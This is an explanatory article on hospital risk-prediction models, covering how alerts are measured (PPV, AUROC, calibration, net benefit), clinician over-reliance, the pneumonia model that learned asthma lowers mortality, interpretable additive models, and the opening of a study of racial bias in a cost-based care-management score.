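# Risk-prediction models in hospitals: when they are safe to act on, and when clinicians rely on them too much

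## How hospitals use risk scores, and how the scores are measured

A risk-prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's recorded data (age, pulse, blood tests, diagnoses) to estimate the chance of some outcome. In hospitals the outcome is usually death, a decline steep enough to need intensive care, or sepsis, a disordered response to infection that can make organs fail. Such models have existed for decades, and software inside the electronic health record now runs many of them continuously and alerts staff when a result passes a set threshold. Whether patients benefit depends partly on how good the estimates are and partly on how doctors and nurses respond to them. Researchers have to measure the two separately because staff can ignore good estimates or act on bad ones.

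About seven in ten American hospitals use such models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that, in a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 69% used predictive AI, which includes older statistical formulas as well as machine learning, and 57% had it built into the electronic record. The most common use was predicting inpatients' course or risks, at 70% of hospitals, which slightly exceeds the overall 69% because it comes from a separate question. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) put the share using predictive AI in 2024 at 71%. The difference between 71% and 69% does not show a decline, because the 2024 figure covers only models that run in or from the record and leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know", which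 the 2025 figure counts as non-users.

Use of predictive models varies between hospitals. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used them, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The difference by electronic health record vendor was about as large. Among hospitals that used Epic Systems, the market leader, 90% used predictive models, compared with 50% of hospitals with other vendors.

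### From the record to the bedside

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) describe how Stanford Hospital in California uses a score called the Epic Deterioration Index. Every 15 minutes, the software calculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, using 31 clinical measures from the record. A higher score means a greater risk that the patient will need the rapid response team (emergency staff called to ward patients who are getting worse), move to intensive care, suffer a cardiac arrest or die. When the score reaches 65, the software alerts the patient's nurse and physician. The alert prompts them to meet for a short structured talk, go through a checklist of reasons why the patient might be getting worse, and consider preventive steps. These steps are optional, so the nurse and physician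 may change the treatment, watch the patient more closely, or decide that nothing new is going on.

Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. The record may contain an old blood pressure reading, the formula may rank patients badly, the alert threshold may be too high or too low, or a nurse with five other patients may close the alert without reading it.

A score of 65 on the index does not mean that a patient has a 65% chance of deteriorating. Stanford's staff tested how well the index predicted deterioration 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 of their patients. At the alert threshold they chose, about one in five alerts was correct, and the alerts caught about one in five events.

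The index is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up a weighted contribution from each variable. Models that people can read in this way are called interpretable. Neural networks can't be read this way, a limitation that *Updating mortality risk estimation in intensive care units* acknowledges for its own models. Developers therefore often add an after-the-fact explanation, a separate calculation that estimates how much each variable raised or lowered a given prediction, but this estimate can be wrong.

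### What a false alarm and a miss cost

Hospitals use risk scores for several purposes, and the consequences of an error differ so much between them that an error rate that is tolerable for one can be dangerous for another.

Alerts on hospital wards are meant to get patients treated sooner. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that mortality in sepsis rises by 7.6% for each hour that proper treatment is delayed after the onset of low blood pressure. If the model misses a case that staff also fail to spot, the patient may die. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time and sometimes leads to blood tests and antibiotics that the patient did not need. The minutes add up, and staff who see mostly false alarms stop looking at alerts closely, which is known as alert fatigue.

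British hospitals face the problem with a much simpler tool, the National Early Warning Score. Its current guidelines call for a medical review at 5 points or more. According to *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, on-call doctors feared getting more alerts than they could manage. Some hospitals therefore let senior ward nurses override an alert when, for instance, a treatment plan is already in place. Nurses may also call for help below 5 points if they are worried about a patient.

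In decisions about admission and discharge, doctors act on low scores rather than high ones. A doctor who sends a patient home because of a low predicted risk will not get a second look 15 minutes later. If the score misses someone who needed a hospital bed, that person falls ill at home. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary admission, with a bill and some exposure to hospital infections, for a patient who would have done well at home.

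Errors do less harm when a model is used to prompt end-of-life conversations. The model estimates the chance of death within a year, and the alert suggests that the doctor ask what care the patient would want. Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, studied such alerts with data from a two-site hospital network in Sherbrooke, Quebec. They treated an unneeded conversation as doing minimal harm but taking up clinicians' time, so they set the alert threshold by workload, at the level where one admission in ten would trigger an alert. A missed conversation can matter a great deal. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* cites a survey in which 70% of Californians said they would prefer to die at home, while only 30% of deaths in 2009 happened there. But doctors may raise the subject without an alert. In Sherbrooke,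 they had recorded the patient's wishes about resuscitation in 69% of hospital stays by people who died within the year, with no alert to prompt them.

Hospitals and insurers also use scores to pick patients for extra care, such as phone calls from a nurse after discharge. Places are limited, so giving one to a patient who does not need it means that someone sicker goes without. Nobody on the ward sees this happen, because patients who are not selected trigger no alert and often leave no record that anyone considered them.

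### Counting right and wrong alerts

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 inpatients, 40 will develop sepsis. The hospital's model flags 60% of those 40 and does not flag 85% of the other 960. This gives 24 true positives (TP), who are flagged and develop sepsis; 16 false negatives (FN), who are not flagged but develop sepsis; 144 false positives (FP), who are flagged but do not develop sepsis; and 816 true negatives (TN), who are not flagged and do not develop sepsis.

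| Measure | What it answers | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | What share of patients with the outcome does the model flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 24 / 40 = 60% |
| Specificity | What share of patients without the outcome does it leave unflagged? | TN / (TN + FP) | 816 / 960 = 85% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | What share of flagged patients have the outcome? | TP / (TP + FP) | 24 / 168 = 14% |
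| Number needed to evaluate (NNE) | How many alerts must staff check to find one true case? | 1 / PPV | 168 / 24 = 7 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients' outcomes, which nobody knows when an alert arrives. The nurse knows only that the model has flagged the patient, and PPV is the proportion of flagged patients who have the condition. For that reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call it the more clinically relevant kind of measure. However, PPV carries over less well from one hospital to another because it depends on how common the condition is. If the same model is used in a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it will flag 6 true cases and about 149 false ones. PPV drops to 4%, and staff must check 26 alerts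 to find each case instead of 7.

Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is nearly useless for rare outcomes. The invented model gets 840 of 1,000 patients right, while a program that never raised an alert would get 960 right.

PPV also depends on whether it is calculated per patient or per alert. A score recalculated every 15 minutes produces 96 results per patient per day, so one patient can set off many alerts, and the PPV will look better per patient. Papareddy and colleagues point out that developers normally test sepsis models once per hospital stay, on past data from a fixed window before the onset of sepsis. This method can ignore when an alert arrives, so an alert that comes after the doctor has started antibiotics may still count as a true positive, even though it came too late to help.

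### Why good ranking is not enough

Developers most often quote the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also called the C-statistic. It measures discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients. Pairing each of the 40 sepsis patients with each of the 960 others gives 38,400 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the sepsis patient has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, so the AUROC summarizes all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use.

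If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the invented model's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 85% correspond to a respectable AUROC of about 0.82. Yet six in seven of its alerts are false. Suppose the hospital wants to miss fewer than 16 patients, so it lowers the threshold until the model catches 32 of the 40. Under the same assumption, false alarms rise from 144 to about 314, and the NNE rises from 7 to about 11. The AUROC is still 0.82 because changing the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

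Some researchers conclude that the AUROC misleads when the outcome is rare, and they prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the AUROC measures ranking, as it should, whereas the alternative changes with how common the outcome is and doesn't directly account for true negatives. They accept that ranking is only one part of a model's performance, and they hold that there is no AUROC threshold above which a model can be called "useful". Their objection to the precision-recall measure seems right, but hospitals still need other figures alongside the AUROC, the first of which concerns the risk number itself.

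### When the number itself is wrong

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome. In a second invented case, a model predicts double the correct risk for every patient. It gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, but only 10 of them have the outcome. Doubling every risk keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. But if doctors treat patients with predicted risks above 15%, they will treat all 100 of these patients, even though the correct risk of 10% is below their threshold.

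Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then have an estimated risk too low to support the more extensive operation.

This happens with models in real use. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. The formulas ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated formula. Choosing by AUROC would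 therefore have led a health service to treat almost twice as many men.

Models become miscalibrated for several common reasons. A model developed at a university hospital, where many patients are very sick, will tend to overestimate risk at a regional hospital where fewer are. A model with too many variables for too little data fits chance patterns in that data, so its high risks come out too high and its low ones too low. Patients, treatments and record-keeping also change over the years, and a model that once fitted stops fitting, which researchers call drift. Statisticians can often correct miscalibration simply by re-fitting the scale of the risks to local data, which leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. But someone has to check calibration first, and *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that it is the measure that studies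 of machine-learning models most often leave out.

### Net benefit

Neither ranking nor calibration takes account of what a mistake costs. Net benefit does, by way of a single number, p, the lowest risk at which a clinician would act:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients. A doctor who acts at a risk of 10% is willing to treat nine patients needlessly to reach one who needs treatment. Each false positive therefore counts one ninth as much as a true positive, which is the weight given by p/(1 − p) = 0.1/0.9. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) compare the calculation to working out the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. True positives are the income, false positives are the expenditure, and p sets the exchange rate.

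For the invented sepsis model at p = 10%, the calculation is 24/1,000 − (144/1,000) × (1/9), or 0.024 − 0.016 = 0.008. The model is worth as much as a test that finds 8 cases per 1,000 patients and raises no false alarms. Treating everyone gives 40/1,000 − (960/1,000) × (1/9), or −0.067, and treating no one gives zero. A model is worth using only if it scores higher than both, and this one does, though it scores only slightly higher than treating no one.

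The net benefit depends on what clinicians do in response to an alert. If they only take a quick look at the patient, they might reasonably act at a risk of 5%, and the same 168 alerts have a net benefit of 0.016. If the response is burdensome and they would reserve it for risks of 20% or more, the net benefit is −0.012, and the hospital would do better without the alerts. The break-even point is 14%, the same as the PPV, because acting on a set of alerts is better than ignoring them only when the share of true alerts exceeds the risk at which clinicians would act. A score can therefore be safe to act on for one purpose and unsafe for another in the same hospital.

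Doctors and patients should therefore set the threshold p before anyone looks at the model's results. Van Calster and colleagues report in the 2024 guidance that clinicians from several countries named thresholds from 5% to 40% for the more extensive operation on ovarian tumours. At 5% a surgeon accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer, and at 40% three for every two cancers. Because the thresholds vary so widely, it is sensible to calculate net benefit across the whole range and check whether the model does better than the alternatives throughout. Vickers and colleagues warn researchers against finding the range where their model does best and then recommending that doctors use thresholds in that range.

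The standard net benefit calculation also assumes that nobody would act without the model, but nurses and doctors recognise a good deal of sepsis on their own. If they would have caught 15 of the 24 true positives in the invented hospital anyway, the alerts add only 9 cases, with the same 144 false alarms, and the net benefit at the 10% threshold falls from 0.008 to −0.007. Taseen and Ethier made this correction in their study of end-of-life prompts by comparing each model with what doctors had actually done. Their four models had C-statistics between 0.79 and 0.86, which most readers would call acceptable to good, but only two improved on usual care.

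A model can rank patients well and estimate their risks accurately, but still be of no use if knowing the risk does not change what anyone does. *Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* illustrates this with deaths.

### Testing on patients the model has not seen

All these figures depend on the patients as well as the model. Developers usually begin with internal validation, which tests the model on data from the same population used to build it. External validation tests the model on patients from another place or period. This is a harder test because the mix of patients, the staff's habits and the way they fill in records all differ. Local validation is external validation at the hospital that intends to use the model, such as Stanford's check of the deterioration index on 6,232 of its own patients. In Chang and colleagues'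 survey, 82% of hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 said they had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, and 71% said they had evaluated all or most.

A model can perform better on past records than on a live ward because the records are complete by the time a researcher extracts them. On the ward, a laboratory result may still be an hour away when the software needs it. To test a model under these conditions, a hospital can run it silently, using live data and storing the scores without showing them to staff. Stanford did this on wards that did not yet have the alerts. A silent period shows how many alerts each shift would have received and how many would have been right. It also shows what happens to high-scoring patients when staff are not reacting to the score, which is much harder to establish after staff start using it.

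### What clinicians do with the alert

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a computer's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring or overriding it when it is right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of over-reliance: errors of commission, in which a clinician follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no advice came. Errors of omission are less visible, and in the invented hospital they threaten the 16 patients whom the model missed. If a nurse takes the lack of an alert to mean that these patients are well and checks on them less often, the patients are worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software.

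When a model gives patients a 14% risk, about six in seven of them should stay well, so one patient staying well does not show that the model was wrong. A sepsis alert is meant to prompt a nurse to check the patient, so checking is not over-reliance. She relies on the alert too much if she treats the patient as septic even though her bedside findings suggest otherwise.

Hospitals often track how many alerts staff accept, but that number alone is almost no help in judging whether they accept the right ones. Two wards could each receive the 168 alerts and start treatment after 84 of them, an acceptance rate of 50%. On one ward, those 84 could include all 24 true cases, and on the other only 12, the number expected if staff had tossed a coin. To tell the wards apart, a hospital needs to measure both the share of right alerts that staff ignored and the share of wrong alerts that they followed.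 Measuring only one can also lead a hospital to adopt a bad remedy. For example, warning staff to be sceptical of the software will reduce over-reliance even if it only makes them dismiss every alert.

Asking clinicians whether they trust a system is no substitute for measuring how they act on its advice, because the two can differ. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Only 57 measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those relied mainly on participants' own reports. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot experiment in which most participants were nurses, participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. The same paper contrasts this result with a 2025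 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying images relied fairly little on AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks and the professions both differed, so the contrast cannot be attributed to profession alone, but it does mean that a hospital cannot assume in advance whether its own staff will tend to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

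## The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists, mostly in Pittsburgh, tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. One of their programs produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule matched the patient records, but a doctor who followed it would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

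### The 1997 study

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of building such a model. Their data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinicians chose 46 variables they knew or suspected were linked to death, including age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. The team built each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352, about 11% of whom had died.

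The methods were logistic regression, a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights, a decision tree, a program that learned if-then rules, a method that looked up the most similar past patients, and three methods built on conditional probabilities.

The team wanted to find patients who could safely stay at home, so they focused on those with low predicted risk. In effect, they took the 10% of test patients with the lowest predicted risk, then the lowest 20%, and so on up to 60%, and counted the deaths in each group. With every model, fewer than 1.5% of the lowest-risk 30% had died. Across the whole range, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. None differed significantly from logistic regression, and the team calculated that confirming the differences would require a study of between 27,419 and 2.6 million patients.

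A difference of one percentage point can matter when death rates are this low. The team repeated the test on reshuffled data for two of the methods. On average, 0.9% of the patients the neural network ranked in the lowest-risk 30% died, compared with 1.5% for the similar-patients method. Thirty percent of the test set is 1,306 patients, so the difference is about 12 deaths versus 20.

For each variable, the database held the most abnormal finding from the first 48 hours in hospital, so the models could use information that a doctor deciding on admission would not yet have. The database also included only inpatients, so the researchers had to assume that anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would be very unlikely to die at home. They could have tested this assumption by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but they considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill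 people would have ended up at home.

### The rule about asthma

The 1997 paper lists asthma among its variables but does not report what any model learned about it. The earlier paper on the rule learner, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), does not mention an asthma rule either. Its sample rules are unsurprising. One is that patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood are at low risk.

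The asthma rule comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), written some twenty years after the project, for which Rich Caruana had trained neural networks as a graduate student. According to the paper, the rule learner produced a rule from one of the pneumonia datasets that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment more than offset their extra risk. None of the 46 variables recorded treatment, so its effect showed up as an effect of asthma. This is confounding by treatment, in which a dangerous condition looks harmless in the data because patients who have it receive more intensive care.

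Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives a more cautious account. The team's doctors said the rule was probably a true pattern. They thought asthmatics probably noticed breathing trouble earlier, sought help sooner, and went directly to hospital or even intensive care. Neither account gives figures, so the explanation remains the doctors' informed guess. Whatever the details, if prompt and intensive treatment kept these patients alive, sending them home because the model rated them low-risk would be dangerous, since they would lose that treatment.

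The team had hoped to try a model on real patients, and the neural network was the most accurate candidate. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network had too. They could have repaired that fault, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they couldn't see what else was wrong with it. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care, and the network might then treat pregnancy as protective. So the team chose logistic regression. It had the same fault, but they could correct it by changing the negative weight on asthma to zero or a positive number.

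The two accounts are compatible. The 1997 paper already called the "black-box nature" of neural networks a weakness, because people can't easily inspect a trained network or add medical knowledge to it. But it does not mention a decision against using one, and its comparison of the models emphasizes their size. The models used between 6 and 46 variables, and one needed only ten numerical parameters, few enough to print as a paper guideline.

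### How much accuracy was at stake

The accounts seem to differ more on accuracy. In 1997 the models were nearly equal. The 2015 paper reports that the neural network was much more accurate than logistic regression on one dataset, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77. It gives the network's lead as only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients, but the table it cites for this lists no neural network.

The wide margin appears to come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which reports AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.774. That study followed 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom doctors had treated at home. A "dire outcome" meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. The team trained each model on increasingly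 large groups of patients and tested it on 686 others.

| AUROC by number of training patients | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,601 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Rule learner | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Simple Bayes | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression scored about 0.04 lower than the network when trained on 1,200 patients, and 0.09 lower when trained on 1,601. The gap widened almost entirely because logistic regression's own score dropped. The authors suggest that their method of selecting variables may have caused the drop. The final formula contained 102 variables, which is a lot for 1,601 patients.

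The rule learner reached 0.851 with 35 readable rules, and simple Bayes, which multiplies a separate probability for each finding, did equally well. Neither differed significantly from the network. Only 79 of the test patients had a dire outcome, so the study could have missed a modest real difference. But the gap of 0.09 mostly reflects one badly fitted formula, so it is poor evidence that hospitals must give up accuracy to get a readable model. On both datasets, the team had a readable model that came close to the best opaque one.

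### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients, with the same split into training and test sets, to see whether a newer kind of readable model could match the opaque ones. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log-odds is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the risk. It is 0 at a risk of 50% and about −2.2 at a risk of 10%. β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the amount one variable adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables, such as age and cancer.

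Each fⱼ is a straight line in logistic regression but can take any shape in a GA2M, where the software finds the shape by combining many small decision trees. The software fits the single-variable curves first, then ranks all pairs of variables by how much they help explain the remaining errors and keeps the best few. The pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

The whole model is a baseline plus a graph for each term, which is a curve for a single variable and a coloured map for a pair. To get a patient's risk, one reads a value off each graph, adds these values to the baseline and converts the total to a probability. The age graph is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If we leave the pair terms aside, an 86-year-old's log-odds of dying are 0.62 higher than those of a 45-year-old with the same other findings,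 so the odds are about 1.9 times as high.

The GA2M had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. Much of its lead over logistic regression came from using curves for variables such as age, which the logistic regression split into categories drawn up by doctors. When the researchers gave the GA2M the same categories, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

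Like the old model, the new one wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk, and its asthma graph showed this. An expert can delete such a term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a term does not raise or lower the predictions overall, because the software centres every term on zero across the training patients.

### What else the graphs showed

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. They proposed to investigate both terms and probably remove or edit them. Caruana also includes heart disease in his 2017 account. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team had not noticed the problem.

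Other odd patterns came from how hospitals had filled in the records. The graph for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, showed a reduced risk at zero, a value no living patient has. Zero meant that the result was normal or that nobody had measured it, and doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well. The model was therefore using the doctors' first impression of the patient. If a hospital began testing everyone, that signal would disappear even though patients' health had not changed.

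The heart-rate graph was even stranger, with a recorded rate of zero for 91% of patients and no values between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly every healthy adult. If a hospital connected this model to its monitors and a patient's pulse was 80, the model would return a number that no data supported. The 1997 paper had explained the coding in a footnote to a table, but readers are more likely to miss a footnote than a gap in the middle of a graph.

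Some features of the graphs remain unexplained, such as the jumps in predicted risk at ages 67 and 86. The paper suggests that retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, though the second jump may also be an artefact. Readers can easily invent a plausible explanation for such a jump, and having one may stop them from checking whether it is right.

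### Where the corrected number comes from

Editing a term takes seconds. In a made-up example, a patient's baseline and other terms add up to −2.1, a risk of 10.9%. An asthma term of −0.3 lowers the total to −2.4 and the risk to 8.3%. If an expert changes the term to +0.3, the total is −1.8 and the risk is 14.2%. If the expert deletes the term instead, the risk is 10.9%.

This patient would go to hospital under any of the three versions. The Pittsburgh clinicians wanted a model whose "low risk" group had a mortality of about 1%, so the edit matters for patients near that level. Another patient with asthma, whose other terms add up to −4.5, has a predicted risk of 0.8% with the original asthma term, 1.1% without it and 1.5% with the redrawn term. A hospital that sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 1% would send the second patient home under the original model but not under either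 edited version.

Nothing in the data supports the figure of +0.3. The doctor needs to know an asthmatic's risk without prompt hospital treatment, and the records contain no untreated asthmatics. Testing the edited model on the other 4,352 patients would not help, because the asthmatics among them had received the same care and had also done well. The edited model would overestimate their risk, and its AUROC would probably fall slightly, so the original model would score better on the usual measures of discrimination and calibration despite being dangerous to use.

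Removing asthma from the data before training does not solve the problem either. The 46 variables also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the model could learn part of the same pattern from them, where it would be hard to notice. Caruana therefore recommends keeping variables like asthma in the data and editing the model after training.

Records of patients treated at home help to some extent. In the 2005 study, doctors had treated 280 of the 686 test patients at home, and 5 of them (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The neural network would have sent 394 patients home, of whom 5 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. The lower rate may not be an improvement, because 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that they would have done just as well at home. The paper's figures imply that 3 of the 5 dire outcomes occurred among those 132, despite hospital care. Doctors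 had presumably admitted them for a reason, which may not have been among the model's variables.

Researchers can test the use of a model without choosing at random which patients to send home. The 1997 paper proposed giving the tool to a random selection of clinicians and comparing their patients with those of other clinicians. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of this general kind with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which clinicians who could see a model's mortality predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Such a trial tests the model as a whole, with doctors free to overrule it. It would need an enormous number of asthmatics to show whether +0.3 is a better value than +0.1 or +0.6.

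The new number is, in practice, a clinician's opinion. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so there is good reason for it to raise the predicted risk, but almost no basis for choosing by how much. A cautious opinion is still better than a figure known to mislead, provided the hospital records which numbers came from data and which from a person.

### The argument for interpretable models

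In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. An explanation added afterwards can misdescribe what the model computes, a risk that interpretable models avoid because their computation is itself the explanation. Rudin also calls it a "myth" that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a 2020 talk with the same title, she went further, saying that people who understand a model can troubleshoot it and end up with a more accurate one.

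The pneumonia studies support the point about accuracy, at least for tables with a few dozen variables, but offer no evidence about X-ray images or free text. Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on a much larger problem, using 195,901 training patients and 3,956 variables to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The GA2M matched boosted trees (both had an AUROC of 0.78) and beat logistic regression (0.75). But it had more than 4,000 terms, too many for a doctor to study graph by graph. The researchers instead show the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. This explains individual predictions well, but a fault like the asthma one could go unnoticed among the other terms.

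The claim about troubleshooting fits this case less well. Correcting the asthma term makes the model safer to act on but lowers its measured accuracy, so a developer who used the AUROC to guide troubleshooting would undo the correction.

People reading a model also find only the errors they recognise. Asthma stood out because the model showed it lowering the risk. Suppose that heart failure would add 0.8 to an untreated patient's log-odds of death, but adds only 0.3 in the records because those patients received good care. The graph would still show heart failure raising the risk, as doctors expect, so nobody would edit it. Yet the model would understate the log-odds of death for such a patient sent home untreated by 0.5, almost as much as the 0.6 difference between the original and redrawn asthma terms above. The 1990s team had readable models and found the asthma problem, but missed the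 problems with chest pain and chronic lung disease.

A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how the patient would do at home compared with in hospital, but a prediction model estimates how similar patients did under the care they received. Making the model readable does not change this. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that although their graphs show exactly how the model reaches its predictions, the predictions still rest on correlations. The asthma term is wrong for admission decisions, but Caruana's 2017 account gives the example of an insurer who should keep it because they want to know how many patients will die under normal care.

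In a 2024 interview with the *North Carolina Medical Journal*, Caruana described a problem that inspecting the model would not solve. If a hospital gives aspirin every day to every patient with a certain heart condition, its records have no data on what happens to those who don't take it, but a graph of the resulting model would still look sensible.

These objections limit Rudin's argument but don't overturn it. A neural network judged only by its AUROC would have passed its tests despite the asthma fault. Someone who already suspected asthma could have checked an opaque model by changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and comparing the predictions, but the team was worried about faults it had not thought of. Reading a model reveals some of those faults, and readable models lose little or no accuracy on data of this kind. That seems reason enough to prefer a readable model for admission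 decisions, though a hospital would still need evidence about what happens to the patients it sends home.

### Additive models in hospitals now

The simplest additive models are already common on the wards. Stanford's deterioration index is one, and most of its alerts are false even though the model is readable. The pneumonia project also produced a readable tool. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) used the same 14,199 patients to develop a rule that sorts people into five classes of risk, then tested it on 38,039 other inpatients, a far larger external validation than most models get.

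The current form of the GA2M is the Explainable Boosting Machine, free software developed by Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of random forests and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. Other researchers convert an opaque model into a transparent one. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) does this for heart transplantation, using nomograms, which are printed scales on which a doctor adds up points. The researchers tested the nomograms on patients from a different period. Ambrosino and colleagues wanted something similar in 1995, a model simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper. Neither line of work shows whether patients do better when a hospital switches to one of these models, because both concern how well the models predict.

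Caruana's experience suggests that few people who act on these models examine how they work. In the 2024 interview he said that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use, and that his team works with clinicians to correct these errors before a hospital deploys the model. After that, many users want only a red, yellow or green light, and would not open the details unless the model strongly disagreed with a decision they were about to make. Catching the errors therefore depends mostly on a small group of developers and clinicians who study the graphs before the model reaches the ward. Researchers have tested separately, in trials, whether an on-screen explanation helps a doctor at the bedside catch a wrong prediction.

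## The care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

The pneumonia models predicted death, the outcome the doctors cared about. Many American health systems have chosen patients for extra care using a commercial score that instead predicts their medical costs. The score predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

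### Equal scores, unequal sickness

The extra care is called high-risk care management. Dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments help people with several chronic illnesses avoid a crisis. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

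Vendors rarely let outsiders examine these models, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access to one through a large academic hospital, which held the scores, the data behind them and the patients' later outcomes. The hospital's software automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctor and prompted the doctor to consider enrolling them. It sent no prompt for patients below that level.

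The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score and asked how sick each group was in the year the score was meant to predict. This is a calibration check carried out separately for each group. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, an unbiased score satisfies

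E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

which means that, at any given score, the average health of the two groups is the same.

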